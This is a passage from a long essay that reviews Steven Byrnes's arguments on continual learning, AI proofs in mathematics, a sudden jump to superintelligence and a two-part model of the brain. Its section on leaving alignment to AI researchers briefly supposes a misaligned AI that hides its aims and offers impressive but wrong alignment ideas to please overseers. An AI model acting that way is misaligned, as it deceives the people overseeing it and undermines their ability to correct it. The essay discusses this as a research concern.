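Newer methods go further. In February 2026 Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces extra weights for the language model. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input. Another Google project, Nested Learning, uses layers that learn at different speeds, so some can adapt right away while others preserve what the model already knows. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the news site Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. The largest version Google tested had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading language model has. Others were more hopeful, including the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted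 a satisfying solution during 2026.

Byrnes called Doc-to-LoRA and similar ideas "cool" but denied that they amount to real continual learning. He added that if such a method did work, the learning would come from code that updates the weights, not from imitation. That is correct, so a success would not refute the argument in his post. But it would still refute the larger forecast that language models will not become AGI if the result were recognizably a language model with an extra training loop.

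A group of models could also learn from one generation to the next. One reader imagined a million copies of a Claude model each working for a week, after which Anthropic would train the next model on what they learned. Byrnes replied that this is equivalent to a model training on its own output and would fail in the long run. The models would make mistakes, training would build those mistakes into the weights, and the next models would confidently reason from them and make more.

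The choice of training text matters because a model that trains on a fair sample of its own output learns nothing on average, since it already predicts that output as well as any model could. If the sample overrepresents the likeliest words, repeated training only raises the probability the model gives them. Improvement has to come from selecting the better outputs or adding outside facts. Readers therefore suggested that the copies should run experiments and have people review their work. Byrnes thinks that training only on finished results might work "a little bit", but not well enough for models to build mathematics from nothing, as humans did. When a reader cited a recent AI success in mathematics, he dropped the argument and wrote that time would tell.

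### Does a new construction count as a new concept?

Much of the evidence since then is about mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models "have not been coming up with new useful conceptual frames". In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the solutions extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because machines that fast would then have produced much more of a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI did release a flood of results, 372 in one day.

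One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard method finds, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages Aaronson received that night from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this sense is a way of writing information with so much repetition that a few random checks will reveal errors. Researchers already had a "long code" and a "short code", and Moshkovitz said this one was neither, but "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

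A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by not much more than the square root of n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

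Neither result gave mathematics a new conceptual framework on the scale of group theory or Cartesian coordinates. Codes, noise tests and recursive constructions were already familiar, and the new code is an unusual member of a known family. Byrnes can argue that the model found it using only concepts in its training data. He has argued something similar about programming. He thinks anyone who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour task by combining familiar pieces, without learning anything.

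This defense is weaker for the proofs than for the programming. Once a model has invented a code that appears nowhere in its training data, it has to prove things about that code and then use those results to prove others. That is a small version of what the linear algebra experiment requires. At ten tokens a line, the Riemann proof would come to 174 million tokens, almost 90 times the two million that the largest context windows held at the start of the year. The models must have saved their results and built on them later, as the advocates of notes would expect, unless Anthropic also updated the weights along the way.

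The proofs are evidence against Byrnes's prediction that a model will break down when it has to work with many new, connected ideas in its context window. The evidence is not conclusive, because a new code and a long chain of lemmas may be much easier to handle than a whole subject in which almost every word is unfamiliar.

Byrnes's point about proof checkers is better supported. According to Aaronson, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean certificate but none that came with one. We would expect this if models still need an outside check to separate their sound ideas from their unsound ones. Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, and neither does founding a company and running it for years.

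It is less clear how much human insight went into the results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes a case from August that suggests otherwise. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, which led to an earlier result on the problem. The same article warns that human expertise can also enter unnoticed when people choose the problems, train the models and check the solutions.

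Byrnes had not changed his position by the time of his December 2026 review, which came out two weeks after the Riemann proof.

### Whether AI research needs new concepts

The reader who defended written reasoning also argued that, even if Byrnes is right about new concepts, automating AI research may not require many of them. Statistics, deep learning and reinforcement learning already have well-developed ideas, and someone could make plenty of improvements just by applying them. Byrnes, however, expects language models to help with the search for a new kind of AI about as much as earlier programming tools did.

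Figures from OpenAI suggest that language models already do more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied a great deal with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Agents also needed more help on longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

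These figures are evidence against the view that language models are a minor convenience. They are weaker evidence against the claim about concepts, because an afternoon's task that a colleague can hand over rarely requires a new way of thinking. OpenAI also stated in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If success rates keep rising on tasks that take weeks and then months, it will become harder to believe that such tasks require no learning. Byrnes has not said at what task length he expects progress to stop.

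Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has changed his view on this question considerably. In 2025 he wrote that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" for language models. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's results in mathematics, including OpenAI's solution, in 88 hours, of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few problems for which a mathematics institute offers a million dollars each.

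Patel kept his view of what models lack. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He then argues that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they often value a theory more than the answer to a particular question. AI companies want a training method that works, and they can measure whether it does. Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

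In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He says current models are worse than people at almost everything, which is close to Byrnes's comparison with chess engines. Unlike Byrnes, he thinks a model with these gaps could still do the research that closes them.

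Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat on. Patel replied that good measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He added that most improvements in training data have come from better filtering and better artificial data, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in anything else. His reply is good for improvements to language models but weaker for inventing something quite different, because an early version of a new method may do badly on every existing measure, and someone has to believe in it despite those results.

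Patel's change of mind reflects one informed observer's reading of the evidence, and others read it differently. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Tests that would separate the two sides

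The linear algebra experiment is the most direct test, but it would be expensive and difficult to do properly. Matrices appear in physics, economics, computer graphics and much ordinary software, and a model trained without all that material might fail because it had learned too little about other subjects. It would help to compare two copies of the model. Researchers could give one copy the textbooks in its context window, along with plenty of time and training in how to write notes, and train the other copy's weights on the textbooks. Byrnes would expect the first copy to fail even if the second succeeded, while his critics would expect the gap to shrink as the first copy's notes improved.

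Patel suggests a harder version, which tests whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Success would severely undermine Byrnes's view, but failure would mean less, because so little text survives from before 1700 that the model might be poor at everything.

A much smaller test, needing only one simple game, would use algorithm distillation. Byrnes proposes that researchers stop recording the teacher well before it has mastered the game, train the student on that partial record, and let the student play on with fixed weights. If the student learned only the game, its scores should level off near the best play in the record. If it learned how to learn, they should keep rising, as the teacher's would have. Byrnes finds it suspicious that a paper he examined does not mention any attempt at this.

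Video games that a leading model has never seen would test the same ability. Patel thinks the speed at which people master a new game is one of the main differences between them and current AI. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online game store, by the end of 2027. That would count against Byrnes if a language model with fixed weights could pick up an unfamiliar game in a few hours, using only its own notes, and keep improving for weeks. But a system that practices a game millions of times while its weights change is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and he has never doubted that those can learn.

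Hardly anyone had understood the Unique Games proof when OpenAI released it. If other mathematicians come to find its new code useful and build further theory on it, a language model will have produced the kind of concept that Byrnes said was missing. That part of his claim will stand if they instead replace the code with something more natural. Moshkovitz suspects that there is a proof using the simpler "half space code", and she also thinks that people have a lot to learn from what she calls "the aliens".

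## How soon and how suddenly a new kind of AI could arrive

If language models stop short of AGI, some other kind of AI may follow them. Preparing for it now makes more sense the sooner it arrives and the less warning it gives. In June 2025 Byrnes guessed that it would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". Based on recent progress, he doubted that anyone would build it in under five years, but he did not rule that out, and he allowed that it could take longer than 25. To people who think this range is too early, he points out that language models did not exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

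Byrnes expects very little warning.

### A core of intelligence waiting to be found

AI safety writers have long used the "foom" in *Foom & Doom 1* to mean a sudden jump from unimpressive to superintelligent AI. Byrnes's version starts from the claim that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that language models lack. His evidence is that the human brain has such a core. People have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so the brain's design can't be very complex. It changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

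In this scenario, a few researchers spend years on toy versions of the algorithm. Hardly anyone else pays attention, much as few people outside the field now care about probabilistic programming, which has enthusiasts and a few niche uses. Then one version begins to do impressive things that language models can't. Byrnes thinks most of the work is done by that point. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, estimates that a similar step would take millions. In calendar time, Byrnes thinks the step would take at most two years, and possibly less than a week if it happens within a single training run.

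Byrnes expects the gap to be this short because a brain-like AI would not learn by imitation. A language model learns human skills from text, so it becomes useful early but then runs short of human examples. A brain-like AI would start with nothing and work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Getting such a program to play like a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. Engineers with a human-level learner could likewise enlarge it, speed it up, make it more curious, or run many copies and merge what they learn. The AI would not need to rewrite its own code for this to happen, although Byrnes thinks that could shorten the gap further.

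The resulting AI would not know everything at first, but it could learn quickly. If its training had left out cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading and experimenting, and end up understanding the subject more deeply than any human expert. Tests for dangerous skills would therefore be unreliable, because the AI could fail one and learn the skill later. Byrnes's central guess is that superintelligence will appear while its developers are still experimenting, before they have deployed any earlier version.

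### Would it fit on a gaming card?

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI running at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU). He thinks developers could train it from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²². He says he bases the guess largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in the post.

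Byrnes's figures are roughly consistent. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ten of them at full speed would finish the training in 23 days, compared with the couple of weeks he expects. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed would take more than three years, longer than the "many months" he suggests.

One commenter reached a larger figure by estimating that a lifetime of human thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that implies the brain performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, though nobody knows the true rate to within a factor of ten. The $200,000 price is about right, since an H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need 208,000 hours, which costs about $200,000 at a rental price of $1 an hour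 and twice that at $2. At the commenter's price, Byrnes's figure would cost about $13,000.

When someone saw no reason to expect AGI within 5 or 10 years if language models fail, the commenter replied that cheap computing is a reason, because many groups can now afford many experiments at this scale. The commenter did not think this alone could raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Someone else asked why the right comparison was one lifetime rather than all of evolution, which would take vastly more computing. The commenter gave both some weight but favored the lifetime, since evolution seems extremely wasteful.

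If the lifetime figure is right, computing power has not been the obstacle since at least 2020, when OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3. The missing piece must then be the algorithm, as Byrnes believes, and nobody can predict when it will be discovered from trends in the price of computing.

Another commenter objected that the brain won't fit on the card. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse corresponds to an adjustable one-byte number, storing them all takes 100 terabytes. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds less than a three-thousandth of that.

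Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. If each synapse passes on about one signal per second, the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals per second, and a good gaming card can perform that many operations in the same time. A brain-like AI doesn't need to store a number for every synapse, since Byrnes's definition does not require simulated neurons. To fill all their synapses in the first 30 years of life, about a billion seconds, a person would have to store something useful in 100,000 of them every second. Many synapses are therefore probably redundant. But Byrnes needs memory to be reduced several thousand times, and nobody has shown that so large a reduction is possible.

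If Byrnes is wrong about this, the AI might need the memory of 1,250 H100s. Any large AI company could supply that, so the jump might be just as sudden. But governments could watch those companies much more easily than the tens of thousands of groups he expects to be able to train such a system.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that a method this much better would make so much money that someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but lists a few that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak examples because nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for them. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, is a better example. He says researchers were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

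Byrnes also drew an analogy to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that its proof need not be extraordinarily intricate, though it might be, because many proofs that took a great deal of work to discover look elegant in hindsight. He made the same argument about the core of intelligence.

His example can now be checked, because a proof appeared seventeen months later. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof's 17 million lines. The rest builds tools, many of them established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean, so the proof may be simpler than its length suggests. Five days after Levent Alpöge released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude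 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the short version passed every check.

Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would make just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate relies on Alpöge's statement that the original would fill 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the statement was a joke. With the real figure of about 60,000 pages, the same conversion gives around 310 pages.

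The outline is simpler still. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. But nobody has found a short proof of the estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a crucial bound underived. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

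Byrnes was right that a problem can go unsolved for more than a century without needing an inhumanly long answer. The first proof was over 200 times longer than it had to be, so how complex a subject looks is poor evidence of how complex its simplest solution is. But no one has found an elegant proof, and one may not exist. The core of intelligence could likewise be the size of a book, with many parts that all have to work.

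A result from earlier in 2026 is a better example of what Byrnes had in mind. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes an AI solution to an 80-year-old problem. The solution was straightforward in hindsight, because the tools already existed and no human had tried that approach. Mathematicians had thought such cases were uncommon among major problems, but one of them, Daniel Litt, guessed that they're "actually not that rare".

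### Whether weaker versions would give warning

Half of a good learning algorithm might already be worth money, whereas a proof is of little use until it is complete. The weaker versions that developers built first would therefore attract attention and investment. The critical commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* considered this a much stronger objection than the one about unclaimed profits. Another commenter expected memory and continual learning to be poor at first and to improve gradually. A third, who had worked in a laboratory that modeled the cortex, hoped that brain-like systems would "learn badly before they learn well", which would give their developers time to think about the dangers.

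Byrnes replied that the bad versions already exist. Researchers have worked on the brain's algorithm for decades, and few people notice because language models do the same things better and more cheaply. He also challenged anyone who expects a gradual transition to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further research. He could not think of one. If engineers got stuck on a detail, they could consult roughly 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

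Progress in language models strengthens this reply. A new method now has to compete with systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it could become quite capable before it stood out. The reply is weaker where language models perform poorly. A mediocre brain-like learner might still sell well if it could control a robot, and Byrnes allows that robotics companies might use an early version profitably. Such use would warn anyone who recognized the method.

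Even well-informed observers do not always recognize a partial success as a sign that full success is near. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 produced a partial result, as the critics would expect before a full proof. The hypothesis says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", but the full proof came three months later.

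### What Lindy's law implies

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander addresses the common view that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He estimates when a new paradigm could arrive without relying on any theory of intelligence. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

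The rule follows from one assumption, that we are at a random moment in the life of the current paradigm. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm will last at least another t years only if that share is no more than T ÷ (T + t), so

P(at least t more years) = T ÷ (T + t)

The probability that the paradigm lasts another t years is one half when t equals its current age, T, and 75% when t is a third of T, which leaves a 25% chance that it ends sooner. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of three or less. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of about five or less. The table adds his date for the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, and the probability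 of a wait between 5 and 25 years, the range Byrnes gave.

| The new advance is as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance of a wait of 5 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 38% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 37% |
| The multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 22% |

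The formula's estimate depends heavily on which row applies. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, which suggests the first row. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, and one could argue that any of the three rows applies to it. He also calls 5 to 25 years "probably" right, while the formula gives that range a probability of less than 40%, with a substantial chance of both earlier and later arrival.

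The assumption that the question is being asked at a random moment is also doubtful, since people are asking it in 2026 because AI is advancing unusually fast. Alexander's own dates allow a small test of the formula. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985, but the landmark came in 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the miss does not refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been 25 years early.

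Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, researchers would repeat the past nine years' work in 2.7 years, which would be the new median. But most of the added researchers work on language models, so effort on alternatives may have grown much less.

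Alexander himself gives a reason to expect delay. Companies have turned to new paradigms when an old one stopped improving with more computing power. Language models still improve with it, so the leading companies won't risk much on anything else. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, saying that OpenAI set AGI back by 5 to 10 years, partly because language models took up everyone's attention. Companies may do little work on a successor until more computing power stops improving language models.

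When language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try out the ideas they already have. Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same speed. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and the data centers now exist. Byrnes agrees that hardware would cause little delay, but he expects the successor to language models to come from toy experiments that few people were watching, and then to overtake language models within months. Only Alexander's forecast would leave the many safety researchers at large companies time to change subjects.

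### Leaving the work to AI researchers

Some people who expect language models to invent their own successor conclude that humans need not spend years now working out how to align it. They reason that if the models can do such original research, they could also work on aligning the successor.

Byrnes distinguishes between help with alignment from language models and help from an early brain-like AI, and he thinks the latter is close to hopeless. An AI with the wrong aims would have no reason to solve alignment properly. At best it would want to impress people, which wrong ideas about alignment often do. Even an AI with good intentions would probably come too late, because by the time it could contribute, turning it into a superintelligence would take only a little more tinkering, while alignment would still need new concepts.

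He welcomes help from language models but still classes them with programming libraries. The Riemann proof makes that classification hard to defend. Alpöge says he steered the work toward a promising analogy, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which no programming library has ever done to a mathematician. If finding the brain's algorithm is a similar kind of problem, language models may well find it, and sooner than people would.

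Even if language models could invent this kind of AI, they might not be able to align it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models can improve without limit only on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Inventing a better learner is fairly close to such a task, since developers can run a candidate and measure how well it learns. They can also test a reward function on small agents in simulated worlds, and language models could run thousands of such tests. But tests on agents too simple to hide their aims will not show what a cleverer agent would do under the same reward function. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker that mathematicians used to confirm within days that they could trust a proof nobody understood.

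If language models brought the successor closer without solving the problem of what to reward it for, that would be worse for safety than if they succeeded at both tasks or failed at both. It would also make early human work on the reward problem more valuable. Ruthenis's argument does leave one large area where the models could help. Byrnes has considered trying to prove that his alignment problem has no solution, and a computer could check such a proof if someone first stated the problem precisely.

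## The brain as a learning part and a steering part

Byrnes divides the human brain into a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of its volume, and a steering subsystem, which supplies the drives and rewards. He bases his account of how rewards become motives on this division.

### What "learning from scratch" means

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his introductory series, Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance. A neural network with random weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive, because nobody can get anything useful from it before storing something on it. Byrnes thinks of the whole cortex as an elaborate kind of memory, which is no use to a newborn until it has stored something.

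The definition allows a lot of innate design. The genome can supply the rules for changing connections, the wiring between regions and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms, although he doesn't think they do. The lessons also don't have to come from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, and people would rightly call the resulting song innate.

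Some lasting changes in the brain don't count as learning from scratch. When a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus grows stronger and the mouse becomes more aggressive. Byrnes compares this connection to a counter in a computer program. The connection may store only one number, whereas a learning algorithm can adjust millions and usually works better with more.

Byrnes's learning side includes the cortex; the hippocampus, which stores memories of events; the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions; the amygdala, which has a large role in fear; and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cortex and striatum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala, fill about 80% of the human brain, and the cerebellum fills about 10%. The steering side is mainly the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem,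 which joins the brain to the spinal cord and keeps a person breathing.

*Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, compares the steering part to what programmers call business logic, which is code that carries out particular rules, such as attaching a certain form to every tax return from California. One of the brain's rules is to produce goosebumps in the cold. Another makes the animal hungrier, less fertile and less sensitive to pain when food is short.

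Such rules need information from the senses, and Byrnes argues that the learning part can't supply it. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is diving, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects the shape and triggers running. The visual cortex could not do this job because each mouse's experience determines which cortical neurons respond to dark shapes, so the genome has no fixed place to attach the escape circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem.

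### From a thought to a decision

Human motives raise the same problem. No gene specifies which neurons will represent a dentist, yet many people dread going to one. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone relates this to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Byrnes's solution is a set of trained predictors that he calls thought assessors.

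Suppose a woman with a toothache considers making an appointment. In Byrnes's model, her brain goes through the following cycle:

1. **Her cortex forms a thought, "I'll call the dentist."** Byrnes counts plans, memories and perceptions as thoughts. What she sees and knows limits the possibilities, so she can't believe that she is looking at a cat on an empty desk.
2. **Thought assessors estimate what the thought will lead to.** Each uses activity in the cortex to predict one signal, such as tears, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One predicts valence, the brain's running score of how good or bad the current thought is. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala.
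3. **Her hypothalamus and brainstem combine these estimates with their own information.** That information includes the pain in her tooth. They produce the actual valence and set off bodily reactions, such as a faster heartbeat.
4. **Her brain keeps or drops the thought.** If the valence is high, the thought grows stronger and can control her muscles, so she picks up the phone. If it is low, the thought fades and another replaces it.
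5. **Errors train the predictors.** Each assessor's connections change to bring its estimate closer to the signal that the steering part produced a fraction of a second later. Her cortex also learns to form thoughts with higher valence.

In the third step, the steering part often has no evidence of its own. If a man feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater, nothing pleasant happens during the 30 seconds it takes him to get there. The steering part then uses the assessor's estimate as the actual valence, and he keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, circuits that respond to warmth override the estimate.

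The woman might also weigh the dentist against a painkiller. Byrnes thinks she has to consider them one at a time, because each thought is a pattern across much of the cortex and the two patterns would need many of the same neurons. Rats seem to do something similar. When a rat stops at a fork in a maze, recordings from its hippocampus suggest that it imagines first one path and then the other.

An experiment on salt appetite shows why a brain might need many predictions instead of one overall score. An animal short of salt meets a situation that it has learned to regard as bad, but that is also a sign that it is about to taste salt. In Byrnes's model, one assessor still gives the situation a bad score while another predicts the taste of salt. The steering part detects the shortage and overrides the bad score, so the animal treats the situation as promising. Other models that represent an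 outcome separately from its current value can also explain the result, so the experiment doesn't favor Byrnes's circuit over them.

### Learning to dread the drill

Bad scores spread backward by the same temporal-difference rule that spread good ones for the robot that put away toys. The error that the rule corrects after each step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a child sits in a waiting room, hears the drill and then feels pain, which counts as a reward of −10. As with the robot, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and both scores start at 0. On the fourth visit, the dentist uses an anesthetic and the child feels no pain.

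| Visit | Error when the drill starts | New score of the waiting room | Error when the pain comes, or doesn't | New score of the drill's sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −2.25 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |
| 4 (no pain) | −3.38 | −6.19 | +8.75 | −4.38 |

After the first visit, only the sound of the drill has a bad score. On the second, the sound produces an error of −4.5 before anything hurts, and the waiting room starts to seem bad too. The fourth visit is painless, which produces an error of +8.75 that the child might feel as relief. The waiting room's score still gets worse that day, because the child hears the drill before the drill's score improves. If a fifth visit is also painless, the waiting room's score rises to about −5.1.

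Byrnes's model departs from the textbook method in several ways. His predictors look only about 0.3 seconds ahead. If each vacation moved a score back by just one such step, a person would need roughly 10 million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. But Byrnes points out that ideas last much longer than 0.3 seconds. The thought "I'm at the dentist" stays active from the waiting room to the chair, so an assessor can connect it with pain after a single visit.

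The textbook score also estimates the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting only the next override. When he looks back on stubbing his toe, 40 seconds of pain doesn't seem twice as bad as 20. A sum of rewards can account for this only with a more complicated reward function. For the child, who feels one burst of pain per visit, the two versions predict much the same thing.

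An override can also end a fear. The therapist David Burns recalls standing terrified on a 12-foot ladder in high school while a drama teacher waited below. After about 15 minutes the fear suddenly vanished, and Burns went on to enjoy working near the theater's ceiling. Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and that the resulting errors retrained the predictors in Burns's amygdala. This is one man's recollection, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't confirm it.

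There is better evidence that the brain computes something like δ. Priestley and Akam (2026) note that dopamine, a chemical messenger, shows key properties of a reward prediction error in many species and settings. But in some spatial tasks, dopamine also rises steadily as animals approach a reward, as a signal for value itself would. Priestley and Akam find the idea that dopamine signals value hard to reconcile with the evidence that it signals prediction errors.

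Byrnes's theory also requires different dopamine neurons to train different assessors. Marblestone points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's learning center. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals are weaker, and the song stays as it is. The brain can therefore base rewards on an internal comparison and change the reward rule to suit the situation.

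None of this confirms the full circuit in people. Byrnes says his reading fits the idea of many separate assessors, but that he has no "super-solid evidence either way". He has worked through a simplified version of the predictor circuit in his head but has not simulated it.

### Same learner, other wants

Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms. He attributes most of the difference in what they learn, such as burying nuts or winning friends, to their rewards. Similarly, one AI learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on which game it plays and what it is rewarded for.

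The update rule shows why DeepMind's MuZero would never start to pursue anything if its reward were always zero. If every score starts at 0, δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, and no score ever changes. If the scores start at random values, each update pulls V(s) toward γV(s′), and because γ is less than 1, all the scores shrink toward 0, so the program never acquires a lasting preference for one move over another.

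A brain-like learner would differ from MuZero in one respect, because the cortex also learns by predicting what the senses will detect next. This requires no reward for success at anything else, so the cortex could in principle learn a great deal about the world this way without wanting anything. Byrnes connects this to Hume's law, the philosophical thesis that facts about the world never imply what ought to be. Not everyone accepts that thesis, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

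People often identify with their ideals and regard hunger or fear as intrusions. Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain much as Byrnes does but doubts that AGI could cause catastrophic accidents, places a person's real self in the learning part and the urges in the steering part. Byrnes thinks this view misunderstands where ideals come from. When someone goes on a hunger strike for freedom, he argues, both the hunger and the wish for freedom come ultimately from innate drives. Without those drives, the striker would have no more reason to care about freedom than about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills.

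*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) collects evidence for this view. Researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseated by stimulating specific cells in what Byrnes calls the steering part. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These are a few unusual cases, and a current applied to one region can affect others connected to it, but they still make it hard to argue that the steering part produces only crude urges.

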